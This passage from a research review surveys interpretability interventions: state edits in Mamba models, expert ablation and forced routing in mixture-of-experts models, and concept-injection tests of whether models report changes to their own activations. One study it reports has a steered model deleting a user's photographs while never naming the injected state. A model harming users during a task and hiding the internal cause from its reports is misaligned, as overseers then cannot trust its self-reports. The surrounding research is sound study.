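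Editing a readable concept could make a model produce a new word much more easily than it could make the model reach a new conclusion. When Wang and Reid edited the recurrent state and the residual stream together, the replacement word appeared among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. They also tested questions that required the model to use the new concept. For example, if an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the correct answer is "Isaac", but the models often produced the edited concept itself.

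In Mamba-3, editing only the recurrent state produced the required answer in 16 of 90 trials. This is a stronger result than it appears, because the unedited model answered only 27 of the 90 original questions correctly. Editing the residual stream as well produced the required answer in none of the trials, so a stronger intervention does not necessarily make a concept more usable.

Readability also did not predict which model would use an edited state. On all six types of task, the intermediate concepts were easier to read from Mamba-2's recurrent state than from its residual stream. But when Wang and Reid used another method to change only that state, the model gave the required answer in 1 of 90 trials. A similar edit to Mamba-3 succeeded in 19 of 90 trials, compared with 1 of 90 for a control edit.

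## Disturbing the signals that route information to experts

An experimenter can also change where information goes without changing the information itself. He and Wu did this with attention in Qwen, where installing a different attention pattern made the model read another row of its table. Mixture-of-experts models have a second kind of routing signal, the router's scores. Because designers divide these models into experts, each expert, or small group of experts, might be a module with its own job, such as mathematics or Arabic. Experimenters can test this by removing experts and redirecting tokens between them.

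### How a layer selects its experts

The router multiplies a token's vector by a table of learned weights, which gives one score per expert. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs:

y = g₁E₁(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ))

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of a selected expert and sᵢ is its score. The weights g add up to 1 in this version, but in OLMoE, a small open model, they add up to less than 1 (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026, *What MoE Routing Controls*). Many models also have a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of its scores. The layer adds its result to the residual stream, and the next layer's router computes new scores from the updated vector.

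Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two. For simplicity, each expert outputs a single number: 1 for A, 4 for B, −4 for C and 0 for D. Their scores are 2, 1.01, 1.00 and −1.

| Change to the scores | Selected experts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 1.81 |
| B raised by 0.02 | A, B | 1.82 |
| C raised by 0.005 | A, B | 1.81 |
| C raised by 0.02 | A, C | −0.36 |

Raising C's score by 0.005 has no effect, because C is still not selected. Raising it by 0.02 makes C replace B, and the output jumps by more than 2. The size of the jump depends on how much B's and C's outputs differ, not on the size of the disturbance. In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that an input drifting at random will first reach a point where just two experts tie, so the first effect of noise is normally a single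 swap like this one.

Such jumps also occur in large models. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced up to three experts in Qwen3.6 and used derivatives, which assume a smooth response, to predict how the gap between two answers' scores would change. The average error was 0.055, and nearly all of it came from later layers switching experts in response to the replacements. When the researchers prevented those switches, the error fell to 0.00025, although the replacements still had 91 per cent of their average effect.

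### Removing, forcing and adding noise

There are two ways to remove an expert, and they can give different results. Zeroing B's output while keeping the selection and weights fixed measures what B contributed to this token, and gives 0.73 in the example. Masking B, by setting its score to minus infinity before the selection, lets C take its place and gives −0.34. This measures how well the layer does without B when it can use the next-ranked expert.

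To force a route, the experimenter adds a bonus to a chosen expert's score. Every expert receives the same input, so a change in the layer's output must come from the choice of experts or their weights. The bonus complicates the result because it affects both. A bonus of 0.02 is enough to select C, with 27 per cent of the weight, and a bonus of 2 raises that share to 73 per cent.

Adding noise to the scores produces routes that the router almost chose. In *Variational Routing* (2026), Li and Wicker added noise earlier, to the token vectors just before the attention step of one layer in a 3-billion-parameter model, and compared the selected experts with the original ones. The overlap dropped sharply once the noise in each number reached 0.5 per cent of the average vector's length. The routing is less sensitive than this figure suggests, because the noise affects every number and, in a vector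 of 1,000 numbers, adds up to about 16 per cent of the vector's length.

### The test on Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (June 2026), Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria tested for modules in Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has one shared expert and 128 others, of which 8 process any given token. They pre-registered the study, fixing their predictions before they removed anything.

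The researchers first ran labelled texts through the model and recorded which experts processed them. For each of six kinds of text (mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they grouped the 16 experts that the router favoured most strongly into a family. They predicted that removing a family would make the model worse at that family's kind of text and have little effect on the others.

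A family had to meet two conditions to count as a module. First, the damage to its own text had to exceed the mean damage from removing 16 random experts, taken over about ten random draws, by more than two standard deviations. Second, the worst damage to other text could be at most a third of the damage to its own. Salomone and colleagues compared languages only with languages and skills only with skills. They checked both conditions on the raw averages and again, more conservatively, using the unfavourable ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

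They masked each family in every layer and measured, in nats, how much less probable the correct next token became. A difference of 1 nat means the probability typically fell by a factor of 2.7.

| Removed family | Damage to its own text | Limit from random removals | Worst damage to other text | Raw averages | Conservative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
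| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass, by 0.002 | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail, by 0.009 | fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | fail | fail |

For five of the six families, removing the family's experts did more damage to its own text than removing random experts, but only Arabic passed both rules. The main run used model weights compressed to 4 bits, which might have blurred the differences between experts, so Salomone and colleagues repeated the removals at the original precision. Arabic was again the only family to pass the conservative rule, with damage of 1.81 nats, and Spanish now narrowly failed on the raw averages too.

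The other results depended on the measurement. Removing the Spanish family looked selective on one collection of passages, but on Wikipedia articles it also damaged Arabic, although the two families share only 2 of their 16 experts. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that the two skills share experts. But the removal looked selective when measured by the probability of the correct solution. The mathematics test had only 25 questions and the general test 80, so the 16-point drop amounts to four answers.

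Removing the code family of experts did not change how many of 60 programming tasks the model solved, but it made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems. These experts therefore help the model process code. It is unknown whether the model needs them to write code, because 60 tasks are too few to detect a small drop in performance.

### Why preferences in routing did not become separate functions

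The families came from the router's relative preferences. A router can favour an expert for Spanish and still send it plenty of Arabic, so removing that expert harms performance in both languages. *What Gets Activated* (2026) similarly distinguishes experts used more for one subject than for others from experts that strongly influence the output.

The routing in Command A+ was also only weakly separated to begin with. Salomone and colleagues measured the overlap between sets of favoured experts, where 1 means identical sets, and found 0.49 between languages and 0.40 between a language and a skill. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier research had found separate experts for languages and tasks, the same analysis gave 0.60 and 0.19. They report only overlaps for this positive control, so it shows that their map can detect separate routing but leaves open whether their removal test can detect a separate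 function.

The families may have been too crude. Each appears to be a single list of 16 expert numbers, masked in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so the test could have missed a module whose experts have different numbers in different layers.

Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic passed because its script and vocabulary are easy for a router to recognise, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. Chinese counts against this explanation because it also has a distinctive script but clearly failed. They acknowledge that they cannot say why Arabic is special.

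In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) examined the same question for individual experts in three smaller models. They ranked the active experts at a token by a routing statistic, such as how often the model uses each one. They then zeroed the highest-ranked expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one, and compared the damage. They tested four statistics at five layers of each model, with 200 tokens for each of the 60 combinations. No statistic reliably predicted which expert mattered more.

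To show that the test could have found an effect, they also ranked the experts by their weight on the particular token. This gave one positive result, in the last layer of OLMoE, with an effect size of 0.231. But that result failed their second statistical test, with a p-value of 0.019 against a corrected threshold of 0.01. They had dismissed a similar effect, 0.222 for one of the routing statistics, because it failed the same test. The audit therefore rules out strong prediction from routing statistics but provides little evidence about weak prediction.

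### What selective, diffuse and absent damage show

Selective damage, as with Arabic, shows that the model depends on these experts much more for one kind of text than for others, even when it can use substitutes. It does not show that the experts are isolated, because their output enters the residual stream and is available to every later layer. Disturbing the routing to a family of experts could cause selective damage even if that family's information spreads throughout the network.

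Diffuse damage may occur because the experts perform a computation that many tasks share, because each expert performs several unrelated computations, or because the removal disrupted the model generally. Masking 16 of the 128 experts in every layer was harmful even when the experts were chosen at random. Comparison with random removals helps to exclude general disruption, but it cannot distinguish one shared computation from several separate ones.

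If a perturbation does no damage, the experts may be unimportant, other experts may do the same work, or later layers may compensate for the loss. When Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 of the experts that Command A+ used most widely, accuracy on the general test fell by only about 11 points.

Removing most of a layer's active experts has little effect on many tokens. Engmann and colleagues zeroed seven of the eight active experts in one layer of OLMoE. In the early and middle layers they tested, the average damage stayed below 0.09 nats. In the last layer the average reached 0.43 nats, but the median was below 0.02, so a minority of tokens accounted for most of the damage.

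Adding noise to the router's scores also shows that the choice of experts matters much for only a minority of tokens. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B on correct solutions to mathematics problems. For each token, they sampled 32 alternative sets with the same number of experts. For 79 per cent of tokens, the alternatives gave the actual next token an average probability above 90 per cent, and the choice of experts made almost no difference. For another 7 per cent, the average was 50 per cent or less. On these tokens, the router's own choice gave the next token a probability of 40.2 per cent, and the best set gave 60.6 per cent.

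Some of that gap is due to chance, because the best of 33 routes, picked in hindsight, will usually beat any one of them. But the router chose the best route in only 0.8 per cent of these cases, compared with the 3 per cent expected from choosing at random. The route clearly matters for such tokens, and a removal test averaged over ordinary text can easily miss them.

### When a single expert matters

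Removing one expert can have a large and specific effect in a model with very small experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied models with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. The router maps each token to a point in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose learned positions are closest to it in direction. Each expert detects one direction in the token's vector and writes one direction back.

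They gave the model the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and disabled the expert with the highest weight in one of the later layers. The probability that the next word would be "brain" fell from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. This shows how much a single expert can affect a prediction, but it comes from one prompt and is among the largest effects they report, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical expert.

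In a broader test, blocking an expert associated with time made time words 34 per cent less probable, and blocking one associated with places made place words 23 per cent less probable. Blocking random experts changed nothing, but this is a weak control. Each token uses only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert would almost always have been unused. Rewriting the place expert's output gave better evidence, because it made place words 46 per cent less probable on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

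Geometric routing may not explain these results, because Ternovtsii and Bilak could steer a model about as well when it had an ordinary router. The small size of the experts probably matters more. Even so, when Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the words each expert promotes, only about 15 per cent of experts clearly specialised in one category.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control in larger models. It added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored one expert's contribution from the clean run and compared the effect with that of restoring other experts active on the same prompt. In Qwen3, restoring one expert produced 51 per cent of the recovery gained by restoring its whole layer, and more than restoring the other active experts did. Using the same expert's contribution from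 a different fact did not help. In Mixtral, which selects two of eight experts, the chosen expert did worse than its active partner, but the selected pair did better than other pairs. The smallest meaningful unit was therefore a single expert in Qwen3 and a pair of experts in Mixtral.

### Forcing tokens onto another route

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, propose a larger unit, the path of experts a token takes through successive layers. They found that tokens on the same path tend to have related meanings, even when they are in different languages. Athmaram and colleagues tested whether these paths also control what the model writes.

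A colon follows different paths in a clock time and in program code. Forcing colons in code onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits in the generated text from 9 to 79 per cent, compared with 2 per cent on a random path. Forcing only the first four generated tokens raised the share to 60 per cent. The first few digits make further digits more likely, so much of the lasting effect comes from the text already generated and not from the routing.

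Forcing the model to use a routing path for religion, built from Chinese words, made English religious words about seven times as likely as forcing a random path did, but their total probability was still below 1 per cent. In a similar test with money, the probabilities shifted but the model did not write more about money. Of the nine topics, the effect was strong only for religion and money.

The bonus had also raised the forced experts' weight from a natural level of about 0.42 to 0.96. With the weight set to the natural level, the religion experts still more than tripled the probability of religious words, while random experts did not raise it. Yet removing one of these experts when the model had selected it without being forced to caused no reliable selective loss. So an expert can push the output towards a topic without being necessary for it.

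Forcing a model to use particular experts can also lower its accuracy when the experts seem well chosen. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) identified experts that a model used more for problems in a subject than for general text, then promoted them while the model solved problems presented as images. In Qwen3-VL, giving these experts a gentle bonus raised average accuracy from 59.2 to 60.7 per cent. Forcing them to the top of the ranking lowered it to 56.4 per cent, about the same as when random experts received a gentle bonus. Promoting the experts helped only when the router could still adapt its choice to each token.

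### Why an expert need not be a functional module

Designers divide a layer into experts to save computation, since a model can have many more parameters if each token uses only a few of them. They fix the number and size of the experts before training begins. The boundaries between experts therefore need not match a division of labour within the network.

Experts in the same layer cannot exchange information there, because they all read the same vector and the layer only adds up their outputs. The hidden units inside a standard expert don't affect one another either, since each computes its value directly from that vector. An expert is therefore a group of units that the router switches on together, not a module in the sense of a part whose units interact mainly with one another.

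Training can discourage experts from specializing by subject. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde point out in *RouterInterp* (2026) that developers usually add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, so that none goes unused. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the penalty forces tokens from one subject onto many experts. Combining unrelated jobs in one expert may also reduce interference, because the expert rarely has to do both at once.

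To find out what experts respond to, researchers broke the activity of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE down into interpretable features. They took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert with only one subject would have all its features in one group. Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features, but most cover several unrelated subjects.

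Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that a single expert is a meaningful unit, but that it specializes in something much narrower than a subject, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They wrote test prompts from automatically generated descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the described expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. This test measures an expert's contribution when the model uses it, but not the effect of removing it.

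Designers can also build functional modules into a model. Salomone and colleagues cite AlKhamissi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to have specialised modules and found that they were cleanly separated.

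## Injecting a concept and checking whether the model can report it

Concept injection tests whether a language model can report a disturbance to its own internal state. The experimenter adds a pattern that represents a known concept, such as bread, to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The model can answer correctly only if information about the injection reaches the computation that produces its statements about its own state.

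### From a word to a vector

The pattern comes from comparing prompts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, asked Claude models to "Tell me about" a word and recorded the residual stream just before the reply. Subtracting the average recording for other words removes most of what the prompts share. The remaining list of numbers is the concept vector, v, which the experimenter adds to the residual stream, h, at a chosen layer:

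h ← h + αv

The strength α has to be moderate. If it is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model writes garbled text or can only talk about the concept.

Adding a vector in this way is also called steering, and researchers have long used it to change what a model writes. If a bread vector makes a model write about bread, the content has reached the layers that choose words. A report requires wider spread, because the injection must also affect how the model answers a question about its own processing. An injection can change what a model writes about without producing a correct report. After an injection of "ocean", one Claude model denied detecting any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

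Naming the injected concept is weak evidence that a model can report the injection. A model steered towards the word "love" may say it is thinking about love only because "love" has become the most likely next word. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

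### The first demonstration

Lindsey told nine Claude models that a researcher might inject thoughts, then tested each by injecting 50 concepts. At the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Abstract nouns such as "justice" worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Random vectors had to be about four times as strong as concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

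The model may claim to detect an injection because the vector makes it more likely to talk about bread, and the claim gives it an opportunity to do so. Lindsey tested this by asking the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread without claiming an injection, but it still reported injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

### The bias towards "yes"

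The main objection is that an injection may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Without an injection, the model normally answers "no", so anything that makes "no" less likely looks like detection. Experimenters can check for this by making the same injection and asking a question whose answer is clearly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

In a small model, the shift on control questions accounted for the entire effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the scores that Llama-3.1-8B gives to "yes" and "no". The strongest injection in the first layer raised this gap by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts, which would have counted as 97.3 per cent accuracy, and by 3.22 on the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation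 of 0.999 and an average difference close to zero.

Lindsey ran similar controls on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers is less sensitive than comparing scores. A shift of 3.2 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 25, which raises a probability of 1 per cent to 20 per cent, but one of 0.01 per cent to only 0.25 per cent. A bias large enough to change a less certain answer can therefore go undetected if "yes" is very unlikely on the control questions to begin with.

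Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls that more closely resembled the real question. They told Qwen3-235B that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half of the trials. At one setting, the model claimed to feel hands in 29 per cent of its coherent replies when a concept was injected. In another control, it agreed in 16.3 per cent of them that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The model reported real injections more often than it agreed to either claim, so a bias towards agreeing explains only part of its performance at this setting.

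At many other layers, bias could explain all of the model's reports of an injection, because the injected model was about as likely to say that another model, described in a transcript, had received an injection as to say so about itself. Where these rates differed, Lederman and Mahowald first interpreted the difference as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt also made the model less likely to report an injection in itself.

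### Asking which position changed

A general bias towards "yes" cannot help a model choose between positions. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked the model which one. It was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83 per cent accuracy. Accuracy on both tasks was above chance only when they injected the concept in early layers. Information about the injection therefore reached the model's answers in these tests, although its "yes" answers had shown no sign of it.

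This test cannot measure false alarms because the model is told that an injection has occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added the option "none" and either injected a concept at one of ten tokens or made no change. They scored only the first token of the answer so that the model could not use its own text as a clue.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
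|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and the choice of labels strongly affected the results. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of undisturbed trials. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test, so an arbitrary concept would probably give lower scores. The models located random vectors of the same size less often than they would have by guessing among the ten positions, so a large disturbance was not enough for them to locate it.

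Transplanting the outputs of attention heads showed that different heads determine whether the model reports a change and which position it names. Groups of 32 heads in the middle layers, called gate heads, influence whether it answers "none". One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, help select the position. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the router heads' position. Restoring the gate heads' outputs to their undisturbed values suppressed the report even when the router heads' outputs still contained the location.

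### Injections that ended before the question

In most of these experiments, the vector is present while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could report an earlier injection. They injected the vector while the model processed a fixed first exchange, then removed it before asking about the injection, so any remaining effect was in the cache.

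With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The signal read from intermediate layers was much stronger, but the last layers weakened it.

The yes-or-no controls don't rule out bias here either. The injection shifted "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on easy factual questions, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that often confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the question about the injection.

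A choice among nine concepts gives better evidence that specific content survived in the cache. Under the best of 24 prompts, a reading two layers from the end carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which concept had been injected, about enough to distinguish three equally likely options. The reading identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

The helpful document had the opposite effect in Llama-3.3-70B, where it lowered detection accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. The Qwen model was most accurate, at 84 per cent, when a vague question followed meaningless filler text. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as retraining worked about as well as one that described it correctly. A low detection rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect injections, and finding the best prompt does little to explain how the model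 detects them.

### Noticing a disturbance without knowing its content

Many models report an injection much more often than they can name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts in two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 in Gemma3-27B.

| Model and source | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
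|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 3.6–53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4.3–31.7%, depending on layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rates for the first two models exclude incoherent replies. Their false-alarm tests were also small, and a model with no false alarms in 30 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent.

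Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Without an injected concept, Qwen gives "apple" a 97 per cent probability when asked to name a word. The wrong guesses therefore seem to come from the model's defaults and show no sign of partial knowledge of the injected concept.

The model also seems to find the concept's name after it detects the injection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the reply, the detection rate barely changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often after injections in the middle and late layers. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct names took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the injected layer. They conclude that the model first registers that something is unusual and finds the right name only if the injection continues to steer it toward that name. They also caution that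 the list test in *Latent Introspection* may show only that an injection made a concept more probable, not that the model recognized it.

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma to two kinds of features. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates many features earlier in the network, each sensitive to particular directions, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. To test whether the model could name the injected concept, they started its reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Resetting the gates lowered naming accuracy only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, so naming depends mostly on other parts of the network.

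They also tested whether some concept vectors push the model towards "yes". If a single direction did this, reversing it would push towards "no". For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, they injected the difference between the two vectors and then its opposite. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both triggered detection, so a single direction can't be the full explanation. However, many of the gates also respond to ordinary negative answers and might affect other questions.

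The models could distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one only after further training that followed the initial training on text. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, false alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

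### An unusual state or an injected one?

Even a model with no bias towards answering "yes" might be reporting only that its state is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that if every trial is either normal or injected, "my state is unusual" and "my activations were changed" are true in the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference.

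Singh and colleagues hold that a model introspects only if it represents its own state as its own. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector became unusually long could detect injections accurately without such a representation. Zou and colleagues accept a weaker standard, under which detecting an internally caused change can count as introspection. Even the simple rule would help measure spread, because its output depends on the disturbance, but that output would not show which concept the experimenter had injected.

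### Use without a report

Injected content can also affect a task that doesn't require the model to detect it. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the bread vector into the text before that reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the bread vector after the reply, did not have the same effect. Because the effect depended on whether the injected concept matched the word, it comes close to use in the sense of recombination. It was strongest in an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detection, which suggests a different mechanism.

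Injected content can also change a model's decisions without appearing in its reports. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a direction that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. Offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent when Ferrara injected sadness. Yet the model never named pain in 2,880 trials in which it was asked what had changed. Using the activations just before the report, a simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly.

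Ferrara also gave the model its own altered answers without the injected state, to test how much it could infer from the text alone. Restoring the injected state added almost nothing to its reports. Without this control, an experimenter could mistake a model's inferences from its own unusual text for knowledge of its internal state.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), an earlier study of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, also found almost no reporting. Ferrara altered several kinds of internal component and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but stated lower confidence after an intervention, and its confidence scored 0.647.

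These results don't necessarily contradict those from Claude or the larger open models, because the models, disturbances and questions all differed. They show that a model's failure to report a disturbance is poor evidence that the disturbance stayed local.

### What training for detection adds

Training can make detection far more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The detection rate of the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, rose from 7.9 to 95.5 per cent, and the model named the concept in 71.2 per cent of trials. None of the fine-tuned models gave a false alarm in the main test.

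This shows that the injection leaves usable information in the activations and that modest changes to the weights can connect it to a report, but not that the original model already made that connection. Training also changed the models in other ways. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of arithmetic word problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, so the trained version is weak evidence of what the original could do.

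The trained detector also generalised less well than its accuracy suggests. It found 64 to 96 per cent of injections when the vectors pointed in much the same direction as those used in training, but at most 9 per cent when they did not. In a separate control, Gemma denied an injection in 94 per cent of trials with random vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa count these denials as correct because the vectors had no meaning, but the injections had still altered the model's activations. The model had learned to recognise a family of concept vectors rather than to detect any change in its state.

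Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to locate an injected sentence. Its average accuracy rose from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent, where guessing gives 10. They also report that the skill transferred to judging which of two injections was stronger. Average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2 to only 52.2 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the best combination of layer and strength reached 100 per cent, so transfer occurred under some conditions.

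Interventions that provide no examples of detection are better evidence of what a model can detect without training on the task. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose about sixfold, though false alarms also increased. Since this change didn't train the model to detect injections, much of the sensitivity must already have been there.

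Learning to report an injection did not help models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the versions fine-tuned to report injections gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Part of the difference arose because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent. Even so, the information that let the fine-tuned models report an injection did not correct their answers.

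## Why a disturbance can die out in a network that is not modular

In Lindsey's experiments on Claude, random vectors had to be about four times as strong as concept vectors to have any effect. Both kinds entered the same network, so missing connections cannot explain the difference. An experimenter who tried only random vectors at the lower strength would have seen almost no response and might have concluded that the disturbed layer was cut off from the output.

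A disturbance can die out in a network that is not modular because later layers shrink it before it reaches the point of measurement, or because other components offset its effect. The intervention may also put the network in a state it never enters by itself, in which case the response reveals little about ordinary operation.

### Activation plateaus

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, 2024) measured how a 12-layer language model's response grows with the size of a disturbance. They pushed one token's residual stream near the start of the network towards a chosen target in up to 100 equal steps, and recorded how far the final activations moved. This distance changed little at first, a stretch called an activation plateau, and then rose steeply.

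The plateau was longer when the target was a random point than when it was an activation from another text. The rise was steepest at step 41 on average for activations from another text, and at step 52 for random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Both kinds of target were about equally far away, so the plateau also extended over a greater distance towards the random points. Plateaus were flatter around real activations than around artificial ones.

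Jaca and colleagues found that doubling a small disturbance doubled the response. This is compatible with a plateau because a proportional response can still be small. A Lyapunov exponent describes only very small disturbances, so we cannot use it to find where the plateau ends.

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length, and either change could cause the response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, kept the length fixed by rotating the activation:

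a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · d

Here a is the original activation, |a| is its length, α is the angle of rotation, and d is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. The squared length of the result is (cos² α + sin² α) × |a|², which equals |a|². If a is (10, 0) and d is (0, 1), a rotation of 30 degrees gives (8.66, 5), which still has length 10. Adding (0, 5) to a instead would give a vector of length 11.2.

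Researchers rotated activations in an early layer and measured the response near the end of the network. The edge of the plateau was the angle at which the response crossed a threshold. They built directions for concepts from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender, and found the edge for pairs of directions and for blends of the two directions in each pair.

Let x and y be the distances a blend has moved along its two directions, each divided by the distance at which that direction alone reaches the edge. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the edge with the curve

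xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the edge is a circle, and only the overall size of the push matters. The edge would be a square if p were infinite, and each direction would have its own independent threshold. An even blend of gender and wealth reaches the edge at an overall size of √2 × 2^(−1/p). This is 1 when p is 2 and 1.05 when p is 2.3, so at 2.3 the blend needs a push about 5 per cent larger than either concept alone needs to have the same effect.

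| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Median p | Mean p |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from matched prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 |
| Features found by a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| Directions optimised to produce a large response | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Main axes of variation in the activations | 1.97 | 2.03 |

The differences between unrelated prompts are the strictest control because they are calculated in the same way as the concept directions and lack only a shared concept. The exponent for concepts also stayed above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

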